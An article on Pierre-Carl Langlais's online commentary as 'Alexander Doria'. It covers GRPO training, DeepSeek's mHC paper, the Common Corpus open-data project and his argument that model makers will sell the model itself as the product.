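# Pierre-Carl Langlais as "Alexander Doria": online commentary on language-model research

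## Who Alexander Doria is and how the account comments on research

Alexander Doria is the pen name under which Pierre-Carl Langlais, a French researcher and co-founder of the AI company Pleias, comments on research into language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He posts short pieces on X and Bluesky as @Dorialexander and publishes longer essays under his own name on his blog, vintagedata.org. In much of his commentary, he argues that developers should train models on text that anyone may use and share. He also argues that AI companies will increasingly sell the trained model itself as the finished product, leaving less room for firms that build on other companies' models. A third recurring argument is that text generated by models and programs can replace much of the web text used in training, even for quite small models. Langlais builds and sells systems based on these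 ideas, so he has a stake in most of the questions he writes about.

### Background

Langlais is open about the link between the two names. On Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers, he has written "author here" as the user Dorialexander in threads about the vintagedata.org essays. On the Bluesky account, he uses "we" when announcing Pleias's releases.

He came to AI from the humanities. Sorbonne University's *LANGLAIS Pierre-Carl* lists him as a postdoctoral fellow in a research group on information and communication, and as coordinator of Numapresse, a project on the history of the French press that uses digitised newspapers. His Mozilla Builders profile, *Pierre-Carl Langlais*, says he holds a doctorate in information and communication from the Sorbonne and was head of research at the firm opsci before Pleias. Open Future's *Common Corpus* (2024), a write-up of his talk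 to the organisation's community, describes him as a digital humanities researcher, a Wikipedian and the coordinator of Common Corpus, a large collection of openly usable training text. In the talk, Langlais said that a model's abilities come directly from the texts it learned from, and that "data issues are cultural issues". When he comments on a new model, he tends to ask what data it was trained on, while other commentators start with its test scores.

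Pleias is a Paris startup. In the slides for a December 2025 talk, *Rethinking AI infrastructure after the synthetic turn*, Langlais (2025) describes the company's customers as "sensitive industries" worried about data quality, compliance and security, and its offer as specialised AI at a fraction of the usual cost.

### Where the commentary appears

Most of Doria's output is very short. In the autumn of 2025, he sometimes posted several times a day on Bluesky, often a single lower-case line about something that had happened that morning (Doria, 2025). On 4 November he wrote that it felt like the end of the copyright wars over AI, since companies were settling and the image-generator company Stability AI seemed to have done well in its case against Getty Images ("if i read correctly", he added). Two days earlier he had passed on a ByteDance engineer's suspicion that the trouble people were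 blaming on bf16, a number format common in model training, might come from an ordinary software bug. Posts like these are guesses, and he usually says so.

His reading notes discuss a paper or release in more detail. When the Chinese company MiniMax released a model on 27 October 2025, Langlais pointed out that its technical report had not yet appeared, then wrote that the company had made a good case in its blog post for controlling the whole technology in order to automate work. His release threads are about his own products. On 10 November he announced SYNTH, a dataset of machine-generated text, and two models trained on it, in six posts over four minutes. In the thread he explains design choices that a press release would leave out. He also calls the models the best of their kind, without citing anyone else's assessment.

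Langlais publishes his long arguments as essays on vintagedata.org and has answered objections to them on Hacker News. He has complained about the lack of serious discussion on his other venues. On 31 October 2025, he wrote that he had grown more appreciative of Bluesky but that it was still "not great". The next day, in a reply about the response to a hiring call, he wrote that "bluesky is almost competitive with LI, suprisingly dead for anything serious in ai" (the spelling is his). LI is presumably LinkedIn, and it is not entirely clear which of the two networks he was calling dead.

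### How a language model is trained

Langlais writes for people who already know how developers make language models, and he rarely explains it in his posts. A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers it contains.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software computes a penalty, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one in two and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. After billions or trillions of tokens, the model continues text fluently and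 has picked up a great deal of fact and style. It is still a poor assistant, because it may well continue a question with more questions, as many web pages do.

Many developers next add mid-training, which applies the same training to more selective data, such as mathematics, code and instructions. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. In one method, imitation, people or stronger models write good answers and the model learns to reproduce them token by token. A primer from PyTorch, the open-source project whose software many developers use for training, compares this to learning chess by copying Magnus Carlsen's games. The pupil may come to play like Carlsen but cannot surpass him.

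Reinforcement learning has no such built-in ceiling. The model produces its own attempts at a task, a verifier scores each one, and the software adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. A verifier can be another model or a few lines of code that compare a number with an answer key, so mathematics is an obvious place to begin. Developers have relied heavily on this stage to make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, but it became routine only recently. In *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, written just after Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, Raschka still classed that model and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as conventional models, trained without reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning.

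### A notebook for GRPO on one GPU

In early 2025 Langlais published a piece of commentary in the form of code. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, which anyone could download. DeepSeek had trained it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that first appeared in the company's earlier DeepSeekMath paper, according to Paniego's *Post training an LLM for reasoning with GRPO in TRL*. Five days after R1's release, the engineer William Brown posted a short program that applied GRPO to a small model. *Granular Format Rewards for Eliciting Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Small Language Models* cites it as Brown (2025). Langlais adapted that program to run on a single GPU, the type of chip used for training, in Google Colab, a service that lets people run code on Google's machines through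 a browser.

GRPO has the model attempt the same question several times and judges each attempt against the others. For attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, the advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question, and the one correct attempt earns 1 while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempt more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these advantages. If three attempts are correct and one is wrong, the wrong one gets −1.73 and each correct one +0.58, so the rarer outcome again changes the model more. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model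 learns nothing from that question.

Using the group mean also makes the method suitable for a single chip. Older reinforcement learning methods commonly train a second network, the value model, to estimate how much reward to expect. Google's *GRPO Demo* explains that GRPO uses the group as its baseline instead, which saves a good deal of memory.

Brown's program trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on GSM8K, a collection of several thousand school mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. A correct answer earns 2 points. The model can earn up to 2 more for form, with half a point for answering in a whole number and the rest for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right tags. A single correctly placed tag earns an eighth of a point. These partial points matter because the model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts earn equal rewards.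 A weak model may get all 16 wrong, and if only correct answers earned points, it would never start to learn. One user reported such a stall with a small Llama model, which could not produce the tags and earned no reward for 30 training steps.

A drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that it removes the scale of the rewards, so a group in which one attempt differs from the rest only in its tags changes the model as much as a group in which one attempt differs by being right. Reports below Brown's code are consistent with this. One user trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model and got 73.24% on the GSM8K test, almost exactly what Qwen's developers had reported for the model before any such training. The format had improved, from frequent errors to nearly none. Another user had reported a rise from 41.6% to about 51% for a smaller model, but the first replied that 41.6% was the score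 of the raw pretrained version and that the instruction-tuned version already scored 49.6%.

A notebook of this kind is therefore better evidence of how GRPO works than of how much it improves a model. But it did let people without a cluster of machines use the method. Brown's users report that the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for about 460 steps in three hours on a single rented A100, a data-centre chip, and nearly filled its 40 gigabytes of memory. On the single GPU in Colab's free tier, they report about 13 hours per pass through the problems for a half-billion-parameter model. Wolfe, in *GRPO++*, describes GRPO as the method behind most open-source reasoning models, but adds that its plain form has subtle faults that can hinder training at scale.

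### A reading note on mHC

A year later, in January 2026, Langlais posted a more typical piece of commentary, a reading note on *mHC* (Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections), a DeepSeek paper about how information travels through a model. In the note he sends readers first to an earlier paper, *Hyper-Connections*, from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. That order helps because DeepSeek's paper fixes a flaw in ByteDance's design, and the fix is hard to follow without knowing what the flaw was.

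A model passes each token through a stack of layers as a long list of numbers. For about a decade nearly all deep networks have used residual connections, in which a layer adds a correction to the list it receives and does not replace it. If *x* is the list and *F* the layer's computation, the next layer receives

*x* + *F*(*x*)

A layer that contributes nothing passes its input on unchanged. This property, called the identity mapping, keeps the signal from growing or shrinking just because the network has many layers.

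ByteDance's researchers widened the single path into several parallel streams. At each layer, the network blends the streams into one input, runs the layer on it and spreads the result back over the streams. It also mixes the streams with one another using a mixing matrix, a small table of weights learned in training. This gives the model more room to carry information between layers without making the layers larger, so it learns faster. But the researchers put no limit on the weights in the matrix, and the effects of successive layers multiply. If mixing amplifies the signal by 10% at each layer, the signal becomes about 3,000 times larger over 84 layers.

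DeepSeek requires that no weight in the matrix be negative and that every row and column add up to 1. If two streams carry the values 4 and 2, a matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) turns them into 3.4 and 2.6, so content moves between the streams while the total stays at 6. A matrix with rows (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9) breaks the rule and produces 4.4 and 3.4, which increases the total by 30% to 7.8 in one layer. Multiplying matrices that obey the rule gives another matrix that obeys it, so the total stays the same at any depth.

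In DeepSeek's experiments on models of 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters with four streams, the constraint made a large difference. The DAIR.AI Academy's summary, *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, places the sudden jumps in loss under the older design at around step 12,000. *mHC Manifold Constrained Hyper Connections*, a reader's notes on the paper (yapwh1208, 2026), gives a maximum amplification of about 1.6 with the constraint and up to 3,000 without it. The figure is 1.6 rather than 1 because the software only approximates the rule. It rescales the rows, then the columns, and stops after a fixed number of rounds. Yang and Gao (2026) criticised that procedure in *mHC-lite* on 9 January, writing in the subtitle that the 20 rounds are unnecessary.

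DeepSeek's paper, *mHC*, attributes substantial performance gains to the earlier design and presents its own contribution as stability and efficiency, but someone who read only that paper could easily credit DeepSeek with the parallel streams as well. The topic was also well chosen. DeepSeek went on to build mHC into its V4 models, with four streams, as Raschka describes, and by July, Zhang, Qin and colleagues were working on expanding the streams further (*xHC*, 2026).

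### Reach

Other researchers read this commentary. Tramel (2026), in slides for a Berkeley talk on synthetic data in pretraining, cites "Langlais, 2026" for the point that a dataset built by listing what a model should know will miss abilities that users tacitly expect. The citation appears in the same slides as Microsoft's papers on its Phi models. The posts on X also have a following among people who look there for research news. A curated list, backlist (2026), selected three of them on 8 and 9 May, with scores between 88 and 92 on its own scale. In one, Langlais reported that he seemed to have confirmed another group's results, known as Aurora, on a 600-million-parameter model trained on his own data, and warned that it was a "very early run".

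## Training data that anyone may use and share

The oldest of Langlais's three main arguments is that developers can pretrain language models without copyrighted work they have no licence for. Since March 2024, Pleias has published a growing collection of text, Common Corpus, to show this is possible.

### What counts as open

*Announcing Common Corpus*, by Langlais and Anastasia Stasenko, another co-founder of Pleias, defines open data as data that people can obtain and that carries a permissive licence. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026), the conference paper on the collection, adds that anyone must be free to use the material for any purpose without asking permission. This test comes from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

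Releasing a model's weights does not make its training data open. DeepSeek lets anyone download R1 but has not published the text it was trained on. Text on the public web is not automatically open either, since the owner of a news site normally keeps the copyright in its articles. American developers often defend their use of such text as fair use, a legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission, on the ground that training transforms the material. Even if a court agrees, the text does not become open, because the defence covers the developer's own copying and gives nobody else the right to share the dataset.

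A French newspaper from 1870 meets Langlais's definition. Pleias accepts any newspaper, and any work by an unknown author, from before 1884, which allows 70 years for a contributor to die and another 70 for the copyright to expire. If the author is known, 70 years must have passed since the author's death or, for American authors, 95 years since publication. The copyright status of later newspapers is less certain. The corpus includes American ones up to 1963 and German ones up to 1957, and Pleias appears to rely on the judgement of the libraries that released them.

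A Wikipedia article also qualifies, although anyone who republishes it must credit its authors and keep the same licence. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) notes that the makers of KL3M, another collection of openly usable text, reject licences with that second condition and so leave Wikipedia out. A GitHub repository qualifies if its owner chose a licence such as MIT or Apache, but not if it has no licence, even when the code is easy to download. A scraped blog normally doesn't qualify. A Creative Commons logo on the page isn't enough to show that the text is openly licensed, because the logo may apply only to a single photograph. Common Corpus does not yet include general web pages identified by such marks.

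### The case for open data

Pleias presented its argument as a rebuttal. Its March 2024 announcement, *Releasing Common Corpus*, describes the release as "contrary to what most large AI companies claim". In November, the company wrote that many people thought training required copyrighted data and that Pleias "is proving otherwise", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Lab PleIAs Releases Fully Open Dataset*. The argument is that if enough open text exists to train a language model, and a model trained only on that text works, then unlicensed copyrighted text is unnecessary.

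One working model is enough to refute the claim that a language model cannot be trained only on text that anyone may use and share. If that model has a billion parameters, a company could still argue that it could not have built its best commercial model that way. Langlais's announcements do not always distinguish between these two claims.

Open data also lets outsiders check what a model learned from. A high test score means little if the training text included the test questions, and people who cannot see that text have to take the developer's word that it did not. Open data is also safer to republish. Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books, went offline after an anti-piracy group intervened, and the maker of GEITje, a Dutch model, withdrew it after complaints about its training text. Researchers who had built on either could no longer repeat their own work.

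Pleias calls the resulting models "auditable", but a commenter on Techdirt's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global* objected that a real audit would trace every output back to the inputs behind it. Common Corpus does not make that possible, but people can search it to check whether a model could have seen a given text, which helps with questions of copyright or test contamination.

### The open data paradox

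Developers rarely use the large amount of text that is free to use. Langlais and colleagues describe an "open data paradox", in which major sources of open content are hard to find online and even harder to find in the web crawls on which most developers train. A crawler can collect a copyrighted news article much more easily than the hundreds of thousands of old books a library may have scanned, because the books' text may be behind a catalogue or inside image files, where the crawler will probably miss it.

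Other material is easy to find but hard to use, more because of the labour involved than because of the law. Wikidata, a database of facts run by the Wikimedia movement, holds about 100 million items in a format made for exchange between computers. Pleias and Wikimedia Deutschland turned statements such as "Q41309 | P:27 | Q171150" into plain words, in this case "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". For a long time, developers also could not easily tell which scientific articles had an open licence. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, now records this, and Pleias used it to select papers.

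### How Pleias built Common Corpus

The first release contained 500 billion words of books, newspapers and other cultural heritage. By November 2024 Pleias had added government documents, code, science and selected web sources, bringing the total to 2,003,039,184,047 tokens, as Willison (2024) reported in *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset*. The conference paper describes a slightly smaller version with 517 million documents. The table gives both versions in billions of tokens. Their categories do not match exactly because Pleias moved some sources between them.

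| Kind of text | November 2024 | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Books, newspapers and other cultural heritage | 926.5 | 886.0 |
| Government, legal and financial documents | 388.0 | 406.6 |
| Code | 334.7 | 283.2 |
| Scientific publications | 221.8 | 281.2 |
| Wikipedia, YouTube transcripts, Stack Exchange and similar | 132.1 | 73.2 |
| Wikidata | not separate | 68.0 |
| Other | not separate | 0.5 |
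| **Total** | **2,003.0** | **1,998.6** |

Version 2.5, which Techdirt covered in March 2026, has 2.267 trillion tokens and adds material from Asia, Africa and Brazil. The additions were needed because, in the version the paper describes, 48% of the tokens are English and 14% French, and there is about 16 times as much Latin as Chinese.

Scanned text needed the most cleaning. Software that turns page images into characters makes many mistakes on old print, so Pleias first estimated the quality of each text. Its tool applies a language detector to every sequence of seven words and counts the sequences that the detector cannot assign to the document's language. For a January 1793 issue of the *Mercure Français*, 41% of the sequences failed, giving a quality score of 59%. The French National Library had estimated that 85% of the words in that document were valid.

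A second model, OCRonos, then corrected errors. The release posts describe a version with 124 million parameters that Pleias trained from scratch, while the paper describes one adapted from Meta's Llama 3, which has open weights but unpublished training data. On badly damaged pages, OCRonos rewrites more text than it restores. Some of the "open" text may therefore contain wording from a model that does not meet Langlais's own definition of open.

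Pleias also replaced personal information with realistic invented values. The standard tool it used recognised phone numbers in only 55–60% of the texts that contained them, and custom search patterns raised this to 85%. To detect racist, sexist and violent passages, which are common in old newspapers, Pleias trained a small classifier on examples that another Llama model had labelled. Pleias then deleted the worst documents or had a model rewrite them.

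### What models trained on it can do

Pleias 1.0 is a family of three models, with 350 million, 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained only on Common Corpus. Pleias did most of the training on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer.

Langlais and colleagues tested the two smaller models on MultiBLiMP, which consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a point of grammar. A model gets a pair right when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score about 0.5. The 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 0.993 in French and 0.983 in English, against 0.989 and 0.987 for Google's Gemma 3 of similar size. It did better than Gemma in Latin (0.925 to 0.730) and Ancient Greek (0.887 to 0.758), but worse in Finnish (0.809 to 0.893) and Hindi (0.916 to 0.966). These differences match the corpus, which is rich in Latin and has less than half a billion tokens of Hindi.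 The scores are good evidence that models can learn grammar from this corpus, but they are little evidence of knowledge or reasoning.

Pleias has made stronger claims for two models derived from the family. They answer questions using documents supplied by a search system (retrieval-augmented generation). GENCI's *Pleias 1.0* (2025), a page from the French state's computing agency, reports that they beat other models under 4 billion parameters on two standard tests and compete with some models of 7 or 8 billion. It also describes legal assistants running on Raspberry Pi computers for people who help victims of sexual violence in Ukraine and the Democratic Republic of Congo. But the page lists Langlais on the project team, so it is not an independent assessment. Pleias also trained these models on several million generated examples, so their scores don't measure the effect of Common Corpus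 alone.

Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, trained identical models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on different datasets, including Common Corpus. On average across ten English-language benchmarks, models trained on their own dataset beat those trained on Common Corpus and the other permissive collections, and the gap widened as the models grew. Two collections of ordinary web text scored highest overall. OpenEuroLLM (2026), a European project, has since called MixtureVitae the first permissive dataset to match or outperform strong non-permissive ones. However, MixtureVitae would not pass Langlais's test, because it includes government web pages on a fair-use argument and pages selected by searching for licence keywords. It also contains a great deal of instruction and reasoning data, which probably explains part of its lead over the other permissive collections.

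The best outside support for the claim that open text is enough comes from a different collection, the Common Pile. Its makers, in an abstract that The Signpost (2025) reprinted, call previous openly licensed datasets "too small or low-quality" to produce capable models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on their collection, and it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 of the same size, according to *The Common Pile and Comma v0.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is several generations behind current models. Open text can therefore produce a useful general model, though nobody has shown that it can produce a leading one.

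### Objections

Size is the most obvious difficulty. Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as Common Corpus contains. Langlais and colleagues argue that much of this is excess. Under the Chinchilla rule, published in 2022, training makes the best use of computing power at about 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest Qwen 3 model has 0.6 billion parameters, which works out to 12 billion tokens, and Alibaba used 3,000 times that. By the same rule, the two trillion tokens in Common Corpus would be enough for a model of 100 billion parameters.

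The reply is weaker than it looks because the rule minimizes only the cost of training a model to a given quality. A company with many users also cares about the cost of running the model, and training a small model for longer improves it without raising that cost. According to the paper itself, two trillion tokens suit models "of limited size", and larger ones need far more. Langlais has since turned to generated text to make up for the shortage.

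The Open Source Initiative's *Why datasets built on public domain might not be enough for AI* also makes a political objection. Large companies have collected data for decades and can afford lawsuits and licences. If open projects use only copyright-free text, they will always have less data, and legislators may conclude that stricter copyright rules do no harm. The article discusses the first release, which contained only public-domain works. Pleias has since added openly licensed ones, but the worry about legislators still applies because copyright lobbyists could quote the phrase "is proving otherwise" to argue for stricter rules.

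Public-domain text makes up 57% of the tokens, and much of it is old newsprint with dated opinions and scanning errors. Langlais and colleagues counter that books and newspapers bring a variety of style that web text lacks, and that over 30% of requests in a sample of ChatGPT conversations involved creative writing. They also suggest that the remaining scanning errors could teach models to cope with typos, but they do not test this.

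The corpus lacks some kinds of modern writing, and filtering cannot add them. Its recent text is mostly official, scientific or technical, and files from the United States patent office alone account for a tenth of all tokens. Everyday modern language comes mainly from Stack Exchange and the transcripts of about two million YouTube videos. The corpus contains almost no novels or journalism from the past few decades, and almost no examples of a user giving instructions to an assistant.

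The licences may be wrong. Someone who uploads a video to YouTube can mark it as Creative Commons without owning the rights to it. Gienapp and colleagues built German Commons, a collection of 154.56 billion tokens, starting from the German part of Common Corpus. Their stricter criteria for licensing and quality cut that part from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion. They do not report how much of the loss was due to licences, so the share of mislabelled text is unknown. They also acknowledge that their own method risks misattribution because it trusts labels from reputable institutions. The Common Pile went further and audited entries independently.

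### Partners and reuse

Several groups that seldom work on the same dataset contributed to Common Corpus. The French Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate supported it through LANGU:IA, a small government venture. They saw it as preparation for the Alliance for Language Technologies, a France-led project with seventeen EU countries, according to MLex's *European project to promote non-English AI models kicks off* (2025). National libraries supplied scans, and Wikimedia's German chapter helped with Wikidata.

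Hugging Face hosts the corpus, and Pleias trained its models with an adapted version of Hugging Face's software. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, backed the first release while preparing its own openly licensed dataset. Mozilla helped with storage and processing and brought dataset builders together to agree on good practice. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group that IBM and Meta founded, included the November 2024 release in its trusted data programme. The corpus now also belongs to Current AI, an initiative that develops shared components for AI in the public interest.

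Other developers have used parts of Common Corpus. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center took the main French dataset for its Salamandra models from it, and the makers of Lucie, a French model, used both its cultural and its administrative texts. GENCI says the developers of Apertus used it too. Nvidia used the corrected scans for NeKo, a model that repairs text, and Anthropic used the corpus in experiments on how models represent concepts.

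In March 2025, Langlais said that seven or eight European projects would use the corpus. His paper counts seven European models by May, and GENCI counts "at least seven" by September. These totals match his prediction, but the paper's includes Pleias's own models, and GENCI's includes NeKo, which comes from an American company. Salamandra, Lucie and Apertus are the only European model families from outside Pleias that the two sources name. Common Corpus has clearly become useful to others, but on this evidence fewer independent projects had adopted it than Langlais's figure suggests.

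### Copyright, regulation and safety

Langlais criticizes how AI companies take text, but he doesn't think paying publishers solves the problem. In his April 2024 talk, reported by Open Future, he said that companies treat whatever is online as free, and he called language models "a corrosive force for the Digital Commons". He expected lawsuits such as the *New York Times* case against OpenAI to end in licensing deals like the one between *Le Monde* and OpenAI. Only the largest companies could afford many of these deals, so a victory for publishers might shut out small developers. The Open Source Initiative fears something similar, although Langlais sees open data as a way around it.

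He treats European regulation as something developers can comply with and as a selling point. AI Alliance's *Pleias Releases Common Corpus, The Largest Open Multilingual Dataset for LLM training* claims that the corpus exceeds the requirements of the EU AI Act. That claim is too strong, because the Act places duties on the companies that supply models and AI systems, and documented data can make some of those duties easier to meet but does not fulfill the rest.

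The same post calls open data "imperative for building safe and auditable models". Safety here means removing toxic passages, protecting personal information and knowing where text came from. In these talks, papers and release posts, Langlais does not address catastrophic risk from AI. He told Open Future's audience that AI is not an autonomous intelligence. He also raised the risk of linguistic bias there, since models may pick up the conversational style of the outsourced workers who help to refine them.

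## The claim that the model is the product

In March 2025, Langlais published two essays on vintagedata.org. In *The Model is the Product*, he argues that companies that train language models will shift from selling raw access to selling finished products, in which the model itself does the work that other firms' software does now. The companion essay, *Actual LLM agents are coming*, discusses how a developer could train such a model.

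At the time, many AI startups sold wrappers, products built on another company's model. The startup's software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), and the startup pays the model's developer for each token. Investors call this part of the market the application layer. Cursor, a code editor, and Perplexity, a search service, were two of its successes.

### The argument

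Langlais begins with GPT-4.5, a very large general model that OpenAI had just released. He took it as a sign that general scaling was stalling, because abilities were growing linearly while the cost of computing grew geometrically. For example, if each tenfold increase in computing produces the same gain, three gains require 1,000 times the original amount of computing. He wrote that OpenAI could not offer the model at anything close to an affordable price.

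Meanwhile, Langlais writes, "opinionated training" was working much better than expected. By this he means reinforcement learning on tasks the developer has chosen, combined with reasoning. His examples include tiny models that had become good at mathematics and coding models that could manage an entire code base. He also mentions Anthropic's Claude playing Pokémon with no dedicated training, but that example counts against his argument, because a model that copes with a game nobody trained it for is showing general ability.

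His remaining premise is about inference, which means running a trained model. Langlais estimated that, after DeepSeek's efficiency gains, the world's available chips could supply everyone on Earth with 10,000 tokens a day from a leading model, or about 80 trillion tokens a day in total. He saw no demand on that scale. When supply far exceeds demand, competition pushes the price down towards cost, so a company that sells only tokens earns little. Model makers would therefore have to sell something more valuable.

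He considered the first such products to be OpenAI's DeepResearch, which searches the web and writes long reports, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained mainly for complex coding. Langlais insisted that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train a new model for DeepResearch to search, click, scroll and combine what it found. Many people had assumed that DeepResearch was OpenAI's o3 model with some search software around it.

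He calls the general pattern "displacing complexity". An example is Pleias's own work on answering questions from documents. A conventional system has separate components to route the question, rewrite it, cut documents into chunks and rank the results, and each can fail. Pleias wanted to replace them with two trained models, one to prepare the data and one to search and write the answer. This moves the difficulty from running the system to training it, and Langlais expects most of the profit to shift to training too.

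Wrappers then face a choice of "training or being trained on". A successful wrapper shows the large labs which products people want. Its outputs also come from the labs' models, so in his view it is designing and generating free training data for its future competitors.

The argument also assumes that a model maker can learn to build applications more easily than an application company can learn to train models, an assumption Langlais supports only from experience. Cheap tokens alone would help wrappers, since tokens are a large part of their costs, and investors were betting on this.

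### Agents and workflows

Both essays rely on a distinction Anthropic drew in December 2024 between workflows and agents. In a workflow, fixed code controls when the model is called and what happens to its answer. In an agent, the model chooses its own steps and tools. A workflow for market research might always run five searches, summarise each result and merge the summaries. An agent might run one search, find that the question is based on a mistake, and change direction.

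Langlais thought most startups selling "agents" were selling workflows. He accepted that workflows could be useful in particular industries, but expected the major progress to come from retraining the model. One reason is that errors compound. If each step of a task succeeds 95% of the time and nothing corrects the failures, a 20-step task succeeds only about 36% of the time. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks can reward a model for noticing and recovering from mistakes, while a workflow can recover only from mistakes its programmer anticipated.

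He also draws on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that used more computing power later overtook those programs. Langlais groups workflows with the programs that were overtaken, because workflow rules are human knowledge about how to do a task.

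But Sutton's lesson is a problem for specialised training too. A developer who picks the tasks and designs the rewards is also building in human knowledge, and a more general model with more computing power might overtake the specialised one.

### A search agent trained in a simulated web

OpenAI had not published its recipe for DeepResearch, so Langlais proposed his own. The developer first collects a fixed set of web pages and writes a program that behaves like a search engine over them. A short stage of imitation then teaches the model the basic form of a search, so that it doesn't begin reinforcement learning with useless attempts. The developer also needs difficult questions whose answers a verifier can check. These can be made by taking a fact from an existing document and writing a question that leads to it.

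In the main stage, the model receives a question, searches, reads the results, opens a page or rephrases its query, and continues until it answers. Its input resembles what it would get from browsing the real web. The verifier scores the answer, and training works as in the GRPO notebook he had adapted earlier that year. A further round can focus on writing the final report.

Training needs the simulation because it would otherwise send too many requests to live websites. If the model makes 16 drafts for a question and opens 100 pages in each, one training step takes 1,600 requests (Langlais says 2,000). At 1,600 a step, 100,000 steps take 160 million requests, or about 62 a second for a month. Many websites would block that traffic. Live pages also change, so one draft could score better than another only because it read a newer version.

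The total depends heavily on the assumptions. A run of 100,000 steps is very long. The small mathematics runs that used Brown's program took about 460 steps, and at that length the same search agent would need only 736,000 requests. But the estimate assumes one question per step, and developers commonly train on dozens at once. Even a short run could therefore reach tens of millions of requests, so the argument for a simulated web is sounder than the specific estimate.

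### The debate on Hacker News

The argument drew 237 points and 83 comments on Hacker News, where some of Langlais's replies to readers improved on what he had published. He had written that DeepResearch searches without any external calls or orchestration, which can't be literally true, because a model only produces tokens and some other program has to fetch the page. In the discussion, he treated the software that runs the tools as separate from the model. His argument depends on the model deciding which page to open.

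He also suggested that specialised training might become cheap enough for any firm. Wrappers would then face a much less harsh choice, since an application company could train a model for its own field without becoming a large lab. This possibility also weakens the prediction that the large labs will take most of the profit.

His reply that demand for tokens was far from met is harder to reconcile with the essay, where he argued that there was too little demand to use the available chips. If customers want many more tokens than they are getting, a seller can make up for lower prices by selling more, and has less reason to abandon the business.

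Langlais also argued that open developers lack records of actions to train on. The web is full of finished reports and code, but people rarely publish the searches, clicks and abandoned attempts that led to them. Common Corpus lacks these records too. A company with a popular product can collect them from its users, so the shortage favours the large labs and the most successful wrappers, which Langlais had credited with "precious user feedbacks".

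### General models since GPT-4.5

The premise that general scaling was stalling has held up least well. Pichai (2026) reported in *I/O 2026*, his May keynote at Google's developer conference, that Gemini 3.5 Flash beat the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro on almost all benchmarks, although Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line. He also announced a chip for large-scale pretraining with nearly three times the raw computing power of the previous generation, and said Google could now spread a training run over more than a million chips. Google would be unlikely to build this if it thought pretraining had run its course.

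The leading models of autumn 2026 are also general ones. Willison quotes Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, which scores Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot at 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53. Langlais could reply that much of the improvement since GPT-4.5 came from reinforcement learning, as he predicted, though the scores don't show how much. But he expected models "explicitly designed" for a task, like DeepResearch, whereas Google uses Gemini 3.5 for its coding platform, its personal assistant and new features in Search.

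### Demand for tokens

In May 2025, two months after the essay, Google was processing about 480 trillion tokens a month, or 16 trillion a day. That was a fifth of the 80 trillion a day for which Langlais saw no demand worldwide. By May 2026, Google's total had passed 3.2 quadrillion a month, or about 105 trillion a day, so Google alone had exceeded his figure for the whole planet.

The comparison is inexact because Langlais was thinking of tokens from a leading model, while Google's total covers all its products and includes cheaper models. Many of the tokens come from features that Google adds to Search without anyone asking for them. But he was wrong to treat 80 trillion as an absurdly high number.

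Spending on computing also suggests that chips are scarce. Pichai expected Google's capital spending to reach $180–190 billion in 2026, about six times the 2022 figure. Rijo (2026) reported in October, in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had listed $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031. This money pays for more than inference, and companies can overbuild, but spending on this scale is hard to explain if Google expected chips to sit idle.

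Prices have fallen less than "free fall" suggests. The table shows what developers charged for a million tokens during 2026, with Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, for comparison.

| Model | Date | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | $2.50 | $15.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| Composer 2.5, standard | May | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Composer 2.5, fast | May | $3.00 | $15.00 |
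| GPT-6.1 Sol | Autumn | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn | $4.00 | $20.00 |

Anthropic's Opus improved while its price fell 20% in roughly half a year. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability has probably fallen much faster, but customers have kept paying for the better model. Langlais didn't allow for this demand, which lets a company that sells the best tokens charge more than one that sells a commodity.

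### Whether closed models are still for sale

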